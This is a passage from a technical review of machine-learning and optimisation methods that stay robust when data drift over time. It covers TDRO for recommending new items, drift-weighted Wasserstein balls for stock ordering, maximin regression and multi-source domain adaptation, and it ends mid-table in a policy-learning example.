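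In these tests TDRO, the modified worst-case method, helped consistently, while S-DRO, the plain version, was unreliable. With CLCRec, S-DRO achieved more than half of TDRO's gain on all items for Amazon and Micro-video, but on Kwai it did 11% worse than CLCRec alone. With GAR, S-DRO did slightly worse than GAR alone on all three datasets, while TDRO did about 10% better on Amazon and Micro-video and 2% better on Kwai.

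The choice of recommender sometimes mattered more than the robust training. On new Micro-video items, CB2CF, an older method with no protection against drift, scored 0.0928, compared with 0.0761 for CLCRec with TDRO. GAR scored 0.0840 alone and 0.0947 with TDRO. If a platform mainly wanted to promote new videos, switching from CLCRec to GAR would help more than adding TDRO to CLCRec, though doing both would help most.

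### Which term did the work

Lin and colleagues also removed each term of the score in turn. These are the Recall@20 results with CLCRec.

| Dataset and items ranked | Neither term | Worst-case term only | Trend term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all items | 0.0106 | 0.0126 | 0.0121 | 0.0130 |
| Amazon, new items | 0.0135 | 0.0160 | 0.0157 | 0.0166 |
| Micro-video, all items | 0.0583 | 0.0643 | 0.0648 | 0.0703 |
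| Micro-video, new items | 0.0623 | 0.0622 | 0.0687 | 0.0761 |
| Kwai, all items | 0.0743 | 0.0797 | 0.0790 | 0.0814 |
| Kwai, new items | 0.0160 | 0.0165 | 0.0145 | 0.0186 |

The results for new items on Micro-video best fit the objection to Group DRO. The worst-case term alone made no difference, the trend term alone helped, and the two together produced about twice the gain of the trend term alone. On Amazon, however, the worst-case term alone produced more than 80% of the full gain for both new items and all items, which suggests that the groups neglected in the past were still worth attending to.

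The Micro-video result doesn't show that worst-case training in general is useless for new videos. S-DRO, which is also a worst-case method without a trend term, scored 0.0719 on the same new items, compared with 0.0622 for TDRO's worst-case term. That gap is more than twice the gap between S-DRO and full TDRO. The two worst-case methods may differ because they use different groups, if Lin and colleagues kept S-DRO's grouping by users, or because one method's settings happened to work better.

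Removing the whole trend term also does not show which part of it helped. The term favours groups on which training most improves results across the catalogue, and it favours recent periods. Setting p = 0 would keep the first effect and remove the second, so comparing with that version would show how much of the gain comes from using dates.

Lin and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9 on Amazon. A stronger trend term tended to improve recall on new items, but beyond some point recall on old items and on the full catalogue fell. The best setting therefore depends on how much the shop prioritises recall on new items over recall on old ones.

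### Users whose items changed little

A defence against drift usually worsens performance when drift is mild. To check for this, Lin and colleagues measured how far the average features of each user's items moved between the training and test data, and split the users into three groups by that distance.

| Dataset | Size of shift | Average distance | Recall@20, CLCRec | Recall@20, with TDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
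| Amazon | Small | 48 | 0.0218 | 0.0254 |
| Amazon | Medium | 62 | 0.0075 | 0.0110 |
| Amazon | Large | 123 | 0.0024 | 0.0027 |
| Micro-video | Small | 13 | 0.1131 | 0.1321 |
| Micro-video | Medium | 19 | 0.0503 | 0.0598 |
| Micro-video | Large | 39 | 0.0116 | 0.0139 |

The users with the smallest shift also gained about 17% on both datasets, so these results show no loss when drift is mild. This is better than in Wild-Time, where worst-period training reduced accuracy on every task even without drift.

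But the table is weak evidence of protection against large shifts. On Amazon, recall for the users with the largest shift rose by only 0.0003, or about 13%, and was close to zero with either method. If TDRO worked mainly by preparing the model for drift, the relative gain would probably grow with the shift. It grew only slightly on Micro-video, from 17% to 20%, and did not grow on Amazon, so part of the benefit may come from better training in general. The distance is also a rough measure of shift, because a user who chose only one or two items in the test period can have a large distance by chance.

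### How strong the evidence is

Kwai is a poor test of drift because its records lack global timestamps, so Lin and colleagues split them at random. Only the Amazon and Micro-video experiments test on later data. The paper also gives two figures for TDRO on all Kwai items, 0.0841 in the main results and 0.0814 in the ablation, probably because two digits were swapped in one of them. Both figures are higher than CLCRec's 0.0743, by 13% and 10% respectively.

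Lin and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than competing methods. They report that TDRO's gains over the unmodified recommenders are statistically significant in nearly every comparison. However, they used one-sample t-tests, which treat the baseline's score as fixed and ignore its variation between runs. This omission matters most for GAR, which they describe as unstable.

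Their code and data are public, but no independent rerun of TDRO seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest evidence is an outside test of its predecessor. Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, applied Group DRO and S-DRO to a recommender that predicts a user's next item from the sequence of earlier ones. Both beat average-loss training on two datasets, in overall accuracy and for particular groups of users. However, the results depended on which groups the researchers chose, and the best results came from a method that uses no groups and trains on the fraction of users in each batch with the highest losses. TDRO also depends on a choice of groups, and Lin and colleagues list better ways of forming them as future work.

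### Later work on drifting recommendations

Some newer recommenders, which generate a code for the item to recommend much as a language model generates words, face a more basic problem with new items. *Can Generative Recommendation Reach Cold Items?* (2026) tested one on successive time windows. In two of the windows, between 25% and 100% of the items to be predicted were new, depending on the dataset, and recall on these was never above about 0.0005. Giving more weight to some old items is unlikely to help a model that almost never suggests a new one. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) found that further training by reinforcement learning did not reliably help with new items either, and suggests that the training objective may need to account for distribution shift.

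In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose an objective of that kind for recommenders built on language models. Their method sorts the training examples into clusters that represent different conditions, such as a lockdown or a sales campaign, and penalises differences in the model's behaviour between clusters. It needs no dates or period boundaries. They report an average improvement of 17% across four kinds of shift, including change over time. The method is designed to learn preferences that hold in all conditions, so its success does not show that training for the worst condition works.

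Penalties of this sort have done badly elsewhere. In *ELBO_TDS* (2025), Zhu, Fu and colleagues tested three of them, including the version of risk extrapolation that penalises the variance of losses, on 13 days of search data from the shopping company Shopee. At predicting clicks on the following day, the three had an AUC of about 0.78, compared with 0.80 for average-loss training. For purchases, they had about 0.84, compared with 0.89. Zhu and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide continuous drift into periods, and that replaying old periods can fit a model to outdated patterns.

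Zhu and colleagues' method randomly alters the training data to imitate the day-to-day fluctuations they had measured, such as shifts in an item's click rate, and trains the model to represent the altered and original versions similarly. In a two-week live experiment, it raised the value of sales per user by 2.33%. They did not test Group DRO or TDRO, so the two approaches have not been compared. But their baseline kept training on fresh data, as a large shop's system would, whereas Lin and colleagues compared models trained once on data from a fixed past period.

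## Decisions with drifting data: allowing a bounded distance from weighted history

Reweighting old records can't account for values that have never occurred, and methods that group records by date need someone to decide where each period ends. Keehan and colleagues avoid both problems by treating each observation as coming from its own distribution, giving older observations less weight, and guarding against every distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the weighted empirical distribution. They apply the method to decisions such as how much stock to order, and judge each decision by its expected cost, unlike work in robust control that uses regret.

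*Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) describes three ways to combine data from several distributions when the target is another, unseen distribution. The first is to average the distributions, usually with a ball around the average. The second is to place a ball around each distribution and guard only against future distributions that lie in all the balls. The third is to guard against every mixture of the distributions, as worst-period training does. Keehan and colleagues use averaging, and argue that separate balls work badly when each distribution supplies a single observation.

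### How a ball changes a stock order

The test case is the newsvendor problem, in which a shop orders stock before it knows demand. In the experiments, each unit short costs 4 and each unit left over costs 1. A shop that knew the distribution of demand would order enough to meet all demand 80% of the time, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

Suppose demand has been exactly 400 every day. A shop that trusts this record orders 400, while a robust shop guards against every demand distribution within a distance of, say, 20 from the record. This is the Wasserstein distance of order 2, the square root of the average squared distance that probability must move, so large moves count for more than in the ordinary version (order 1).

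The best robust order is 415. In the worst distribution for that order, demand has an 80% chance of being 390 and a 20% chance of being 440, neither of which has occurred before, and the expected cost is 40. An order of 400 has a worst-case expected cost of 80, which occurs when demand is certain to move to 420.

| Demand tomorrow | Cost of ordering 400 | Cost of ordering 415 |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | 20 | 35 |
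| 400 | 0 | 15 |
| 420 | 80 | 20 |
| 440 | 160 | 100 |

The robust shop pays 15 a day as long as nothing changes. With a radius of 40, it would order 430 and pay 30 a day.

The order of the distance also matters. With a distance of order 1 and no upper limit on demand, the ball adds the same amount, four times the radius, to the worst expected cost of every order quantity. The robust order quantity is then the same as the ordinary one, so the ball gives no protection. Keehan and colleagues used a distance of order 2 in their experiments because order 1 gives a "somewhat degenerate" kind of robustness.

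### Measuring drift and sample size

Suppose we have $T$ past observations $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_T$, one from each of the distributions $P_1, \dots, P_T$, and the decision will be applied under a new distribution $P_{T+1}$. The drift profile is a list of bounds $d_1, \dots, d_T$, where $d_t$ limits how far $P_t$ can lie from $P_{T+1}$. If the distribution moves by at most $\rho$ at each step, the latest observation has a bound of $\rho$, the one before it $2\rho$, and so on. The bound applies to every piece of probability, so none may move further than $\rho$ in one step.

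The bound on distance from the weighted history doesn't specify the direction or pattern of the drift. Much earlier work on robust decisions with changing data relied on a specific model, such as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

The weighted history puts probability $w_t$ on observation $\xi_t$, with weights that add up to 1. Two quantities describe it:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_t w_t^2}, \qquad D_p = \left(\sum_t w_t d_t^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

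$N_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted observations that would give an equally precise estimate. It is 70 for equal weights on 70 observations and 1 if a single observation has all the weight. $D_p$ is the weighted drift, an average of the bounds in the profile, where $p$ is the order of the distance.

Keehan and colleagues illustrate this with four observations, 1, −1, 2 and 3 in date order. Drift is at most 1/3 per step, so the profile is 4/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3. With p = 2 and a radius of 2.75, the best weights are 0, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45, to the nearest 0.05. They give

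$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{0.20^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.45^2} \approx 2.7, \qquad D_2 = \sqrt{0.20 \times 1 + 0.35 \times \tfrac{4}{9} + 0.45 \times \tfrac{1}{9}} \approx 0.64.$$

The weighted mean is 1.85, compared with 1.25 for the plain average. The ball also contains the weighted history shifted up by 2.75, which has a mean of 4.6. No mixture of the four observations has a mean above 3, so the ball covers a continuing upward trend that worst-period training would leave out. It also covers an equally large fall, because it limits the size of a shift but not its direction.

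### The guarantee

The main theorem limits the chance that the next distribution lies outside the ball. If $\hat P_w$ is the weighted history and $\varepsilon$ the radius, then

$$\Pr\left[W_p(\hat P_w, P_{T+1}) \ge \varepsilon\right] \le \exp\left(-c\, N_{\text{eff}}\,(\varepsilon - D_p)^{2p}\right).$$

The ball's radius must cover the weighted drift, with enough left over to cover sampling error. The chance that the next distribution lies outside the ball falls exponentially as the effective sample size grows. If the distribution lies inside, the expected cost of the robust decision is at most the worst-case cost the shop calculated in advance.

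The proof first treats every observation as if it came from $P_{T+1}$. Replacing one observation then changes the weighted history only in proportion to that observation's weight, so a large error is unlikely by McDiarmid's inequality. The proof then pairs each hypothetical observation with a real one at most $d_t$ away, so switching to the real sample adds at most $D_p$ to the distance.

The theorem requires independent observations within a bounded range, and this form of it also requires the radius to exceed $D_p$ by a sufficient margin. Its bounds are very loose. In the December 2025 version of the proof, c is $1/(2\Delta^{2p})$, where $\Delta$ is the width of the range. If $\varepsilon - D_p$ is a tenth of that width, a 95% guarantee requires about 600 effective observations when p = 1 and about 60,000 when p = 2. For the four observations above, even with a range as narrow as −1 to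 3, the theorem would guarantee only that the chance of failure is at most 90%.

More dimensions make this worse. With p = 1 and ten quantities, such as the demand for ten products, halving the expected sampling error can take about 1,000 times as many observations. The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing weights than for setting a radius. Keehan and colleagues recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, trying several values on past data and keeping the one that works best.

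### Why the best weights reach zero

For a given radius, the strongest guarantee comes from the weights that maximise

$$N_{\text{eff}}\,(\varepsilon - D_p)^{2p}.$$

Spreading weight over more observations raises the first factor, but it also puts weight on older ones, which raises $D_p$ and lowers the second factor. The table shows this for the four observations.

| Weights, oldest to latest | Effective sample size | Weighted drift | Value of the objective |
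|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 34 |
| 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 | 0.53 | 49 |
| 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 3 | 0.72 | 51 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 4 | 0.91 | 46 |
| 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.45 | 2.7 | 0.64 | 55 |

The shape of the best weights follows from how a small increase in one weight changes the logarithm of the objective. Increasing $w_t$ lowers the sample-size term at a rate of $2N_{\text{eff}}w_t$, because adding weight to an observation that already has a lot makes the sample less even. It also lowers the drift term at a rate of $2D_p^{1-p}d_t^p/(\varepsilon - D_p)$, which is larger for observations with larger drift bounds.

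At the optimum, the two rates must have the same sum for every observation with a positive weight. Otherwise one could improve the objective by moving a little weight from an observation with a higher sum to one with a lower sum. Solving for the weight gives

$$w_t = \max(0,\; a_1 - a_2 d_t^p),$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are constants that are not negative. Under steady drift, $d_t$ grows with age, so the weights fall. They reach zero at the age where even the first sliver of weight adds more drift than it is worth in sample size. The oldest of the four observations only just misses out.

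With p = 1 and steady drift, the weights fall linearly with age and reach zero at $\varepsilon/\rho$ steps. If the radius is 30 units and demand drifts by at most one unit a day, observations 30 or more days old get no weight, because the demand distribution may have drifted by the whole radius since then. With higher p, the weights stay level for longer and then drop more sharply.

The derivation doesn't need the bounds to grow with age. A shop with seasonal demand could set a smaller bound for last December than for last June when ordering for this December, and the formula would give last December more weight. The shop would have to know the seasonal pattern already, since the data contain only one observation from each distribution.

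### Triangular weights, windows and smoothing

Triangular weights fall in a straight line to zero. They are exactly optimal for p = 1, and Keehan and colleagues find that they reach at least 98% of the optimum in their wider comparison. Two more familiar schemes are exponential weighting (or exponential smoothing) and a window, which weights the latest observations equally and drops the rest.

For p = 1, the best window is about $\tfrac{2}{3}\,\varepsilon/\rho$ steps long. In the example with a radius of 30 and a drift of one unit a day, that is 19 or 20 days. The best smoothing rate in the same example is 3/31, so each day gets about 10% less weight than the day after it.

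The table compares the schemes at their best settings when drift is slow and the record is long. It gives the objective as a share of its highest possible value.

| Weights | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 100% | 98.6% |
| Best window | 89% | 93% |
| Best exponential smoothing | 89% | 76% |

These gaps matter less than they may seem, because the objective is in the exponent of the guarantee. If the best weights limit the chance of failure to 5%, then for p = 2 the limit is about 5.2% with triangular weights, 6% with a window and 10% with smoothing. Smoothing does badly at p = 2 because it never fully drops old observations, and squaring makes their large drift bounds count for more.

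With equal weights on the whole record, the theorem eventually stops giving any guarantee, even though the sample grows every day. If the radius is 30 and the data drift by one unit a day, this happens from day 59 onwards, when the average drift bound reaches the radius.

### A ball around every observation

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2024), Rychener, Esteban-Pérez and colleagues place a ball around each data source and guard against the distributions that lie in all of the balls. If each dated observation has its own ball, the natural choice is to give older observations a larger radius. The intersection could be small, because a future distribution has to be close to every observation.

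Keehan and colleagues show that the intersection stays too wide even if nothing ever changes. Suppose again that demand is always 400. Every ball is centred at 400, so the intersection is the smallest ball. Its radius must allow for a single observation being misleading, and a thousand more observations of 400 do not reduce that allowance, because each has its own ball. The allowance may even grow, since the balls must share an overall 5% chance of error. A ball around the weighted history can shrink in the same situation, because it combines the observations.

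With ordinary random demand, the reason is easy to see for p = 2. The squared distance between one observation x and a distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$(x-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

A ball around one observation therefore needs a radius of at least $\sigma$ to contain the true distribution. The formula depends only on the mean and standard deviation, so an intersection of such balls cannot rule out a distribution because of its shape, however much data the shop collects. The minimum radius also grows with the number of products. If ten products have independent demands, each with a standard deviation of 15, every ball needs a radius of at least $15\sqrt{10}$, or about 47.

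This objection applies when each source is a single observation, but Rychener and colleagues designed their method for sources that each supply many. A hospital with thousands of records a year could put a fairly small ball around each year's distribution, and requiring the future distribution to lie in every ball might then be useful. Computation would still be an obstacle because finding the worst distribution in the intersection of the balls is NP-hard in general. It takes polynomial time if either the number of sources or the number of dimensions is fixed.

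### Simulated stock orders

Keehan and colleagues tested the methods on simulated newsvendor problems. In one version of the paper, 1,000 consumers each buy one unit with the same probability, which starts at one third. At every step, the probability changes by a random amount between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The newsvendor sees 70 past demands and orders for the next step. The results are averages over 100 simulated histories, with 1,000 possible next steps for each.

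They compared four methods. Equal weighting and exponential smoothing choose the best order for the weighted record, without a ball. The intersection method uses one ball per observation and doubles the radii if the balls have no distribution in common. Their own method uses a single ball around the weighted history. They considered windows only in the theory.

In that version, every method used the settings that gave it the lowest average cost in hindsight. With almost no drift, the bounded-distance method cost the same as equal weighting and smoothing, and the intersection method cost about 10% more. The tuning partly explains why the bounded-distance method's robustness added no cost, because the possible settings included a radius of zero and equal weights, which reduce the method to ordinary averaging.

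In a more realistic version, each method has to select its settings by training. Equal weighting then does best at low drift. Smoothing and the robust method do slightly worse, because training does not always pick the settings that would reproduce equal weighting, and the intersection method does worst. In a third version, smoothing does slightly better than the robust method at low drift, which Keehan and colleagues attribute to smoothing having one setting to tune instead of two. Defending against drift thus seems to worsen results only slightly in these simulations when drift is low, and the loss comes largely from having to learn that no defence is needed.

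When drift is moderate or large, the robust method has the lowest cost and equal weighting does badly. The robust method's advantage over smoothing grows with drift and with the number of products. With ten products, it reaches about 11% at $\delta = 0.05$ and 15% at $\delta = 0.1$. Some of the growth with the number of products comes from the design, because $\delta$ applies to each product separately, so more products mean more total drift. Triangular weights perform as well as the optimal ones, to within the standard error.

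These gains come from changing the weighting and adding a ball, and the experiments do not separate the two effects. Testing triangular weights without a ball would separate them. The ball probably matters more, because switching from optimal to triangular weights made so little difference, and because the intersection method, which also guards against a worst case, also improves relative to smoothing as drift grows.

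Planning for a worst case may not be the best way to get this gain. At $\delta = 0.1$, mean demand can move by up to 100 units in one step. If a shop knows the current mean exactly, and we ignore random variation around the mean, ordering the current mean has an expected cost of 125. Ordering 60 units more has an expected cost of 80, because the change stays below 60 units 80% of the time. A shop could find that order by estimating how much demand usually changes from one step to the next, without considering a worst case. None of the four methods does this directly. The robust method may have performed best because its ball allows for a change that equal weighting and smoothing ignore.

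The simulations also satisfy the theory's assumptions of independent observations and steps of limited size, and they contain no sudden breaks. Real demand could easily violate both assumptions.

### When the drift rate is wrong

The theory assumes that the drift bound is known. *The Nonstationary Newsvendor with (and Without) Predictions* describes this as a common limitation of earlier work on stock orders under drift, which either assumed a known level of drift or added other statistical assumptions. Keehan and colleagues reply that users can choose the drift rate by cross-validation, just as they choose the radius. Only the ratio of the radius to the drift rate affects the optimal weights.

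The formula shows the effect of choosing the weights with the wrong rate. Suppose p = 1, drift is slow and the record is long, and the right triangular weights would limit the chance of failure to 5%. In the table, the radius stays fixed and only the rate used to choose the weights changes.

| Assumed drift rate | Limit on the chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One third of the true rate | No guarantee |
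| Half the true rate | 22% |
| The true rate | 5% |
| Twice the true rate | 10% |
| Three times the true rate | 17% |

Underestimating drift is worse than overestimating it, because it leaves too much weight on old observations, whose drift alone can be as large as the whole radius. Overestimating drift discards useful data, but the remaining observations are still relevant. When the rate of drift is uncertain, it is therefore safer to assume somewhat faster drift than the best estimate, at least if the radius stays the same.

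Cross-validation can't detect a kind of change that hasn't happened yet. If the record covers ten quiet years, cross-validation will select a low drift rate and a small radius, and a pandemic in the eleventh year could move the distribution far outside the ball. Unlike worst-period training, this method allows for new conditions, but in practice it relies on the next change being about as large as past changes. That is reasonable for demand that changes gradually, but it does not cover abrupt drift.

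A longer record does not remove the need for caution either. Using the last $s$ steps adds error from drift roughly in proportion to $s\rho$, while the sampling error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{s}$. For one-dimensional data and $p = 1$, the best $s$ is proportional to $\rho^{-2/3}$, and the radius needed then scales as $\rho^{1/3}$, so drift that is eight times slower only halves the radius. History older than the best $s$ steps does not help, and the shop still needs this radius for as long as the drift continues.

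### Sets that shrink as data accumulate

Aigner, Bärmann and colleagues (2023), in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization over Time*, study a setting where that cost does disappear. A planner repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, such as where to station ambulances, and after each round sees one of a finite number of possible outcomes. At first the ambiguity set contains every distribution over these outcomes, so the planner prepares for the worst one. As data arrive, the set narrows around the observed frequencies.

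One version of the set contains all distributions whose Euclidean distance from the observed frequencies after t rounds is at most

$$\varepsilon_t = \sqrt{\frac{2K\log(2/\delta_t)}{t}},$$

where K is the number of possible outcomes. The allowance for error, $\delta_t$, shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$, so that the true distribution lies in all the sets at once with a chosen probability. The radius tends to zero, and the robust decision approaches the one that the planner would make knowing the true distribution.

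Solving a robust problem exactly in every round would be slow, so Aigner and colleagues take one gradient step towards the worst distribution and then choose the best decision against the resulting distribution. They prove that the average gap between the worst-case loss of these decisions and that of the exact robust ones shrinks at a rate of $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ over T rounds. They call this gap dynamic regret. It measures how closely the faster method approximates the exact one, but does not measure how well either method copes with drifting data.

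All of this assumes that the outcomes are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If 10% of a firm's first 9,000 deliveries were late but 50% of the next 1,000 were, the overall frequency is 14%. With 95% confidence, the formula gives a set in which the chance of a late delivery is at most 21%, so the firm would prepare for a worst case far milder than its current conditions. If half of all later deliveries were also late, the set would not include 50% until the firm had recorded about 225,000 deliveries. Weighting the history towards the latest 1,000 deliveries would already put the centre of the set near 50%.

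## Using data from the target period to rule out some shifts

Most of the ambiguity sets so far are built from past data alone, but users often know something about the period in which they will use a model. A hospital sees this month's patients before it learns their outcomes, and a manufacturer may expect a recession. Such knowledge can exclude some futures from the set and so reduce conservatism. Guo and colleagues used later records without outcomes to align a network's features across periods, but this helped little. The methods below instead use target data to redraw the ambiguity set. Most comparisons use explained variance, ranking quality or average reward, not regret.

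### Maximin effects and two opposite periods

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, studied linear regressions whose coefficients change from one group of records to another. When records are dated but have no known groups, they suggest using blocks of consecutive observations as the groups. Their maximin effect is the set of coefficients that maximises explained variance in the worst group, where explained variance is the reduction in squared error relative to a model that ignores the inputs. The ADAPT simulations use the maximin effect as the comparison method.

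Suppose there is one predictor, with mean 0 and variance 1, and its true coefficient in some period is b. A model with coefficient $\beta$ then explains

$$V = 2\beta b - \beta^2.$$

The table shows what happens if b was +1 in one period and −1 in another.

| Model's coefficient | Explained variance when b = +1 | Explained variance when b = −1 | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
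| 0.5 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 |

Any coefficient other than 0 does worse than having no model in one of the periods, so the maximin answer is 0. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that, in general, the maximin effect is the weighted average of the periods' coefficients that is closest to zero. A slight reversal in one period can therefore reduce the maximin effect to 0, even if the effect in another period is strong. For example, coefficients of −0.1 and 1 give 0, whereas worst-period training with equal noise would choose 0.45.

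With equally many records from the +1 and −1 periods, average-loss training would also choose 0. The two methods differ when one sign is rare. If the coefficient was +1 in nineteen years and −1 in one, average-loss training chooses 0.9, which explains 0.99 of the variance in an ordinary year and −2.61 in a reversed one. The maximin model gives up almost all the explainable variance in the ordinary years to avoid the large error in the reversed year.

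A coefficient of 0 is prudent if nobody can say which sign is more likely and acting on the wrong one does serious harm, as with a drug that helped patients in one period and hurt them in another. It is too cautious as a forecasting rule when there is good evidence about the sign, because some small coefficient with the more likely sign would then improve predictions on average. It also still makes a prediction rather than abstaining, and because it gives every patient the same predicted risk, it doesn't help a hospital decide whom to treat first. A vanishing effect seems most useful as what Meinshausen and Bühlmann call a "warning sign" that ordinary regression may mislead.

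They tested the method on ten years of minute-by-minute prices for twelve financial futures, forecasting the next minute's change in the euro–dollar rate. Ordinary regression fitted the early training data well, but its fit worsened later in the training period, and it did much worse on the test data. The maximin model, trained on three blocks of time, was steadier, and its test performance matched its training performance. However, they forecast only one series, and the score rescales every model's predictions to the same variance, so it doesn't penalise a model for shrinking its predictions too far.

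### Fixing the inputs

Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, extend the maximin effect to any regression method and add inputs from the target. They assume complete records from L sources, which could be past periods, and target records without outcomes. Their ambiguity set is

$$\mathcal{C}(Q_X) = \left\{\left(Q_X,\ \sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l P^{(l)}_{Y|X}\right) : q_l \ge 0,\ \sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l = 1\right\},$$

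where $Q_X$ is the distribution of the target inputs and $P^{(l)}_{Y|X}$ describes how outcomes depended on inputs in source l. For the hospital, this means this month's patients, with outcomes that follow any mixture of past years' patterns.

The set excludes futures in which patients resemble those of an earlier decade. It may also include futures that worst-period training omits, because this month's patients may not resemble any mixture of past ones. If the inputs haven't changed at all, the two sets are identical, so unlabelled inputs don't make training any less conservative under pure concept drift. For example, patients' ages and test results can't be used to tell whether a coefficient is now +1 or −1.

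The robust model is a weighted average of the sources' own models $f^{(l)}$:

$$f^* = \sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l^* f^{(l)}, \qquad q^* = \arg\min_q\ \mathbb{E}_{Q_X}\left[\left(\sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l f^{(l)}(X)\right)^2\right].$$

This is again the point closest to zero, but distance is now measured on the people the model will serve. A user can compute it in three steps.

1. Fit a separate model to each source, with any regression method.
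2. Apply all the models to the target inputs and average the product of each pair's predictions.
3. Find the weights that minimise the average squared prediction, which standard software does quickly.

Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014) had already computed maximin effects in *Magging* by combining separate estimates. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo add a correction to the second step because errors in the fitted models would otherwise distort the weights.

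A small example shows how the target inputs matter. Suppose outcomes are measured from zero and one year's model predicts 2 for younger patients and 1 for older ones. Another year's model predicts 1 for younger patients and 3 for older ones.

| Share of older patients in the target period | Weight on the first model | Prediction for younger patients | Prediction for older patients |
|---|---|---|---|
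| 10% | 0% | 1 | 3 |
| 30% | 58% | 1.58 | 1.84 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 | 1 |

When older patients are rare, their large prediction under the second model adds little to the average, so the method uses that model. When they are common, it switches to the first.

Two later papers apply the idea to classification. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) reports a lower worst-case loss than Group DRO and average-loss training in a numerical example. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) also handles data from a single source by splitting them into subsamples and treating each as a source. All these methods need enough target inputs to estimate their distribution. Xiong and colleagues, whose GUARD method also fixes the input distribution, describe a 2026 proposal by Kim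 and colleagues that protects against errors in the estimated input distribution when the target sample is small.

### Simulations and Beijing's air

In simulations with three to ten sources, Wang, Bühlmann and Guo's method always had higher worst-case explained variance than average-loss training, Group DRO and importance weighting, which reweights old records so that their inputs resemble the target's. Importance weighting did about as badly as average-loss training, since matching the inputs doesn't help when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. But the score was the worst case over the same ambiguity set that the new method optimises over, so some of its advantage came from the choice of score.

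The real data were measurements of fine-particle pollution and weather from twelve monitoring sites in Beijing between 2013 and 2016. Five sites were sources, and the other seven were targets, for which the method had weather data but no pollution data. In 15 of 16 seasons, the new method explained the most variance at the worst target site. Group DRO did slightly better in the winter of 2015.

This result is weaker evidence for a defence against temporal drift than it looks. The experiment used training and test data from the same season, so the shift was between places, not over time. Group DRO used a neural network, while the other methods used boosted decision trees, which often do better on tabular data of this kind. The comparison covers only the worst site, so it doesn't show whether the method lost accuracy at the others.

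### Narrowing the mixtures with a few outcomes

Unlabelled inputs from the target period cannot rule out any mixture of the past relations between inputs and outcomes, so every mixture stays in the uncertainty set. *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations* (2024) says that methods that allow every mixture are often too conservative for certain targets because the set is so large, and recommends using prior knowledge to shrink it. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo let users restrict the mixing weights to a region around a guess, which can be based on expertise or on a few target records with known outcomes.

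They tried both in a simulation with four sources, one of which had 60% of the weight in the target mixture. A guess based on just 20 target outcomes improved on the unrestricted method. An equal-weights guess made the results worse when the region was small, because the region then excluded the true mixture. A model trained only on the target outcomes was worse than the unrestricted method with 20 or 50 outcomes and better with 100, but it never beat the version that combined the two kinds of data.

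The best evidence on dated records comes from a suicide-risk study by Xiong and colleagues. They introduced ADAPT, which drops mixtures that predict recent outcomes badly, and also ran a maximin model that kept every mixture. The table compares both with average-loss training on all data up to a given year. The last row shows what share of a fresh model's AUC above 0.5 an eight-year-old model had lost.

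| | Average-loss training | Maximin | ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC, tested on the latest training year | 0.800 | 0.730 | 0.815 |
| Mean AUC in 2020, models from earlier years | 0.846 | 0.808 | 0.881 |
| Performance lost after eight years | 12.1% | 5.2% | 7.7% |

The maximin model's accuracy fell the least over time, but only because it was lower to begin with. Even in 2020, after a change of diagnosis codes and at the start of the pandemic, it was less accurate on average than a model trained in the ordinary way. Its coefficients were the most stable of any method's and also the smallest. Shrinking them all equally would not have changed the ranking of patients, so the low AUC means that the method also distorted the predictors' relative importance. The filter probably explains much of ADAPT's advantage, but not necessarily all of it, because the maximin model also used zero as its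 baseline, whereas ADAPT starts from an estimate for the current period.

### Choosing actions when only the outcomes change

The same approach can help with choosing actions. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, study policies, which are rules that choose an action for each person based on that person's details. They assume that the mix of people stays the same while the rewards of the actions may change, as when an advertiser has the same customers but their tastes change. The advertiser can use unlabelled data from the target period to check whether the mix of customers has stayed the same.

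They limit the change by relative entropy, a measure that is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they diverge. It splits into a part for the inputs and a part for the outcomes:

$$D(Q_{X,Y}\,\|\,P_{X,Y}) = D(Q_X\,\|\,P_X) + \mathbb{E}_{Q_X}\left[D(Q_{Y|X}\,\|\,P_{Y|X})\right].$$

Earlier methods put a single limit $\delta$ on the total change in the mix of people and their outcomes. Their worst case can therefore include a change in the mix, although the user knows that this hasn't happened. Wang, Ren and colleagues instead keep the mix fixed and apply the limit to the change in outcomes for each kind of person. Every future they allow is also allowed under the single limit, so their worst case is no worse than that of the earlier methods.

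Suppose an employment agency must offer one of two programmes to everybody. Its clients fall into two equally large groups, and $\delta = 0.1$.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
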